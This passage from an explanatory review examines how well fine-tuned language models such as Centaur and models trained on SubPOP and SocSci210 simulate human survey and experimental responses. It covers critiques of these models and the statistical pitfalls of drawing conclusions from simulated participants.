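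The study scored only averages. A model that predicted the right average for every category could still miss all the disagreement within it.

### Fine-tuning on opinion polls

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to predict how a group's answers to a survey question are distributed. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys and the share of each of 22 American groups that chose each option. Training minimises the average KL divergence between these shares and the model's probabilities for the options. Suh and colleagues mainly used base models, which do better at this task than post-trained ones.

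They tested the models with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. Suppose a four-option scale runs from 0 to 1 in steps of a third, and people split evenly between "very likely" and "somewhat likely". If a model puts all its probability on "very likely", half of it has to move one step, so the distance is 0.17. If the model puts it all on "very unlikely", the distance is 0.83.

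The table gives the distances for Llama 3 70B. One test used Pew surveys on topics absent from the training data, and the other used the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

| Source of the predictions | New topics | Different survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every option equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Few-shot prompt, five examples | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Best zero-shot persona prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
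| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The few-shot prompts included the answer shares for five similar questions, yet they did worse than prompts that gave only a persona. Suh and colleagues think the required output format may partly explain this. Fine-tuning clearly helped with all four models they tried. Their abstract reports a reduction in distance of up to 46 per cent. However, compared with the best prompt for each model, the reduction calculated from the published scores is 32 to 40 per cent on new topics and 34 to 42 per cent on the different survey.

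Fine-tuning also helped with groups the model had not been trained on. The training data did not separate people by age, but fine-tuning Llama 2 7B closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the persona prompt and the resampled human answers for age groups, compared with an average of 47 per cent for the 22 trained groups.

A model could achieve this by learning what Americans in general think and ignoring the group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's predictions for one level of education with real answers from another. People's answers differ more the further apart their levels of education are. The fine-tuned model, unlike the model before fine-tuning, reproduced this pattern across six levels, although its training data covered only two. In the laptop surveys, fine-tuning removed most of the real differences between customer groups. Suh and colleagues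 may have had a better result because they used many more questions per group.

More data would probably help, but slowly. Fine-tuning on a quarter of SubPOP gave 72 to 78 per cent of the improvement from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral 7B's distance on new topics from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice that of resampled human answers.

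### Fine-tuning on experiments

In an experiment, researchers have participants in different conditions read or do different things before answering the same question, to see how the answers change. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 such studies, all on nationally representative American samples. Each training example contains a person's demographic details, what that person read, the question and the answer.

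They fine-tuned two post-trained models and compared the predicted and actual distributions of answers under each condition, again using the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the best SFT result in each test.

| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After | Uniform guess | Resampled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
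| New studies | Llama 3 8B | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| New conditions in known studies | Llama 3 8B | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| New questions in known studies | Llama 3 8B | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.086 |

In the headline results, Qwen improved by 26 per cent on new studies and Llama by 71 per cent on new conditions. Llama improved by only 30 per cent on new studies, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

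The 26 per cent improvement is also relative to a weak baseline, because Qwen's original predictions were no better than a uniform guess. Telling the unmodified model to reason before answering reduced its distance to 0.166. GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt reached 0.161, so the fine-tuned model did only slightly better than good prompting.

New conditions are easier to predict because the model has already learned how people answer the same question in the study's other conditions. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models can predict how a change in the text shifts people's answers but misjudge the baseline, and that training on the same study provides that baseline.

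The low distance in the table could also arise because most experimental treatments change answers only slightly. Suppose a treatment raises some people's answers on a seven-point scale and lowers nobody's, for an average rise of 0.3 points. The distance between the two conditions is then 0.3/6, or 0.05. A model that repeated the answers from the untreated condition would score 0.05, better than the 0.063 in the table, while predicting that the treatment does nothing. The published baselines are a uniform guess and resampled human answers, so they don't rule out this explanation.

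Fine-tuning made predictions for individuals slightly worse in new studies. Kolluri and colleagues measured accuracy by how close each prediction was to the person's answer, relative to the length of the answer scale. Qwen's accuracy fell from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. The researchers explain the fall with an example of ten men of the same age answering on a scale from 0 to 2. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. A model that always predicts 1 is 60 per cent accurate, while one that draws its answers from the correct distribution is only 54 per cent accurate, because it often predicts 0 for someone who answers 2.

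A developer has to decide whether to predict individuals or populations before rescaling a model's scores. DPO gave the best individual accuracy for Qwen, 74.0 per cent, but a distance of 0.181. GPT-4o's relatively high accuracy also seems to come from giving answers near the middle of the scale. Its answers had a standard deviation of 0.154, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama.

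### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur as a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each prompt contains the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, and the model predicts the next choice.

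For participants kept out of training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for the particular tasks. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 per cent for the person's actual choice.

Centaur also generalised to experiments that differed from those in its training data. It was trained on a task about spaceships searching planets for treasure, and it predicted choices well in a version about magic carpets, with a loss of 0.51 against Llama's 0.63. It also did well on a gambling task with three options, although the closest tasks in its training had two. On logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had excluded from training, the loss fell from 1.92 to 1.65.

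Critics asked whether Centaur had learned how people approach these tasks or only the patterns in their sequences of choices. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from seeing the participant's earlier choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even without a task description, but did worse than them on some other tasks when it lacked the earlier choices.

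In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues.

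The instruction to choose J is a questionable test, though, because the prompt still contained the participant's earlier choices. Those choices plainly did not follow the instruction, so a good predictor should have ignored it. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it makes some use of the task. The result with only the sequence of choices is harder to dismiss.

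In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur make a whole series of choices by itself. Predicting a participant's next choice from their earlier ones can be much easier. Suppose one of two options pays out more often for the first 50 of 100 rounds, then the other does, and a participant switches after round 55. The rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a simulated participant following it would never switch.

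In a task like this, Centaur predicted single choices better than the original Llama. But when Centaur generated its own choices, it adapted only weakly after the payouts changed, and in some runs not at all. Llama's behaviour was closer to the pattern the researchers were looking for, but that pattern came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people.

In another gambling task, for which human data were available, people explore more when they have more rounds left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people on the same task and explored in a similar way. The two groups analysed different statistics, so a simulated participant can apparently match people on one reasonable measure of a task but not on another. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting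 test outside its training data. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found further differences in short-term memory and reaction times, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

### Fine-tuning on a pilot study

Most researchers have no dataset like Psych-101, but many run a small pilot study before the main one. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested whether a pilot would provide enough data to fine-tune a model. They used an unpublished dataset from an experiment in which 929 Americans played robbers choosing between two beaches with treasure. A queen announced, truthfully or not, where she had placed new security. Participants estimated the chances that it was at the first beach, the second or both, then attacked one beach or gave up. The announcement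 and treasure values varied across the eight conditions.

The researchers first had GPT-4.1 play the game without fine-tuning, giving it each participant's demographic details. Its 929 simulated players produced only 19 different sets of beliefs, compared with 340 among the human participants. The model never gave up, and it nearly always attacked the beach it rated most likely to be secure, which people did only 24.7 per cent of the time.

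Fine-tuning on about 30 people from a single condition raised the number of different belief sets to between 244 and 374, depending on how the researchers chose the sample. Every fine-tuned version at least halved the distance between simulated and human beliefs. After training on a quarter of the participants in all eight conditions, the model attacked the beach it rated most secure in 24 per cent of cases, almost exactly the human rate. Training on equal numbers of people from each ethnic group did not reliably improve the match for minorities.

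More realistic variation in a model's answers helps researchers plan a study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two conditions, a researcher needs about 250 people in each if the standard deviation is 20, but only about 63 if it is 10. A researcher who relied on a model whose answers varied too little would recruit too few people.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the original study's statistical analysis on the simulated data. The analysis estimates 22 regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one variable, such as a belief, predicts another, such as the choice of beach. In the human data, 13 of them were statistically significant. The best fine-tuned model reproduced 10 of the 13 with the right sign, but three of the other nine were also significant in its data. The model fine-tuned on a random sample from one condition produced the greatest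 variety of beliefs but reproduced none of the 13.

Some mismatch would be normal even with real people. If a new human sample had an 80 per cent chance of detecting each real effect, it too would detect about 10 of the 13. The false positives are more worrying. If the nine remaining effects were zero, about one in twenty of them would be significant in a new human sample, rather than one in three.

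### Better predictions and wrong conclusions

These results are compatible because a study usually measures a difference, and errors cancel in a difference only if they are the same on both sides. More realistic answers therefore do not always give more realistic conclusions.

Suppose that people who read a charity's leaflet donate 52 dollars on average and people who don't read it donate 50, so the leaflet's effect is 2 dollars. One model predicts 62 and 60. It is wrong by 10 dollars both times but gets the effect exactly right. After fine-tuning, it predicts 51 and 51. Its average error has fallen from 10 dollars to 1, and the effect has disappeared. In general,

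$$\text{effect}_{\text{model}} - \text{effect}_{\text{people}} = \bar{e}_{\text{leaflet}} - \bar{e}_{\text{no leaflet}}$$

where *ē* is the average amount by which the model's answers exceed people's in a condition. Fine-tuning to predict answers reduces the size of these errors but does nothing in particular to make them equal. The same holds for differences between groups of people, such as supporters of two parties.

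Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, yet the coefficient estimated from its labels was off by about 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. Simulating more participants narrows such intervals but does not move them closer to the true value.

Errors of this kind also appear in larger comparisons. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects from 156 published experiments. But depending on the model, up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations.

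### Validating simulated participants

Researchers often justify using simulated participants in one study by showing that the model matched people in a related study. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that it can't support firm conclusions about human behaviour. They draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions under which a model's answers could simply replace people's.

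- The model's training data must not contain the scenarios being studied or others of the same kind to which the researcher wants to generalise. Otherwise a good match may only show that the model remembers published results. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely release the data needed to check this.
- Replacing people's answers with the model's must leave unchanged the averages from which the researcher calculates the result. In the leaflet example, the errors would have to be equal in both conditions. A researcher who already knew that would hardly need the simulation.

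The alternative is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the rest, as some market researchers do. One such method, prediction-powered inference, estimates a population average as

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} - \lambda\,\big(\bar{f}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{f}_{\text{others}}\big)$$

Here *Ȳ* is the average answer of the people in the human sample, *f̄*_sample is the model's average prediction for them, and *f̄*_others is its average prediction for a much larger group from the same population. Suppose that 100 people donate 52 dollars on average, and that the model predicts 60 for them and 58 for 10,000 others. Both predictions are too high, but the difference between them suggests that the sample happened to contain generous people. With λ = 1 the estimate becomes 50 dollars, and with λ = 0.5 it becomes 51. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If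 the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human average.

This method protects against the model's bias when the human sample is large enough, but so far it has saved little human data. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave no more precision than 11,275 human decisions would have. In two large social surveys with 100 human answers each, the gain was at most 14 per cent. Better models should increase these gains, but only up to a limit, because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

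Hullman and colleagues see more room for using simulations to choose which studies to run with real people, but false positives can defeat that purpose. If 10 of 100 possible effects were real, a model with the highest detection and false positive rates in Cui and colleagues' comparison would find about 8 of them, but it would also report about 75 of the 90 effects that aren't real. Only about a tenth of its discoveries would be real, the same share as in a random selection. Ranking the effects by size might work better, but small differences in rank would mean little.

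Simulation can still succeed on coarser questions. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used Centaur to choose between theories of how people compare two products. Over 25 rounds, AI agents designed experiments for which two theories made different predictions, ran them on Centaur and rewrote the theory that fitted worse. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. Their mean squared errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories at the start. Theories developed in the same way with human participants reached 0.018, but they were developed on the same experiments used to test them.

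The task suited Centaur because each choice was independent of the last, so the model's reliance on sequences did no harm, and because it closely resembled a task in the training data. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator used in this way needs to capture only the behaviour that the theories predict differently. They recommend switching to human participants once the remaining theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from what the model was trained on.
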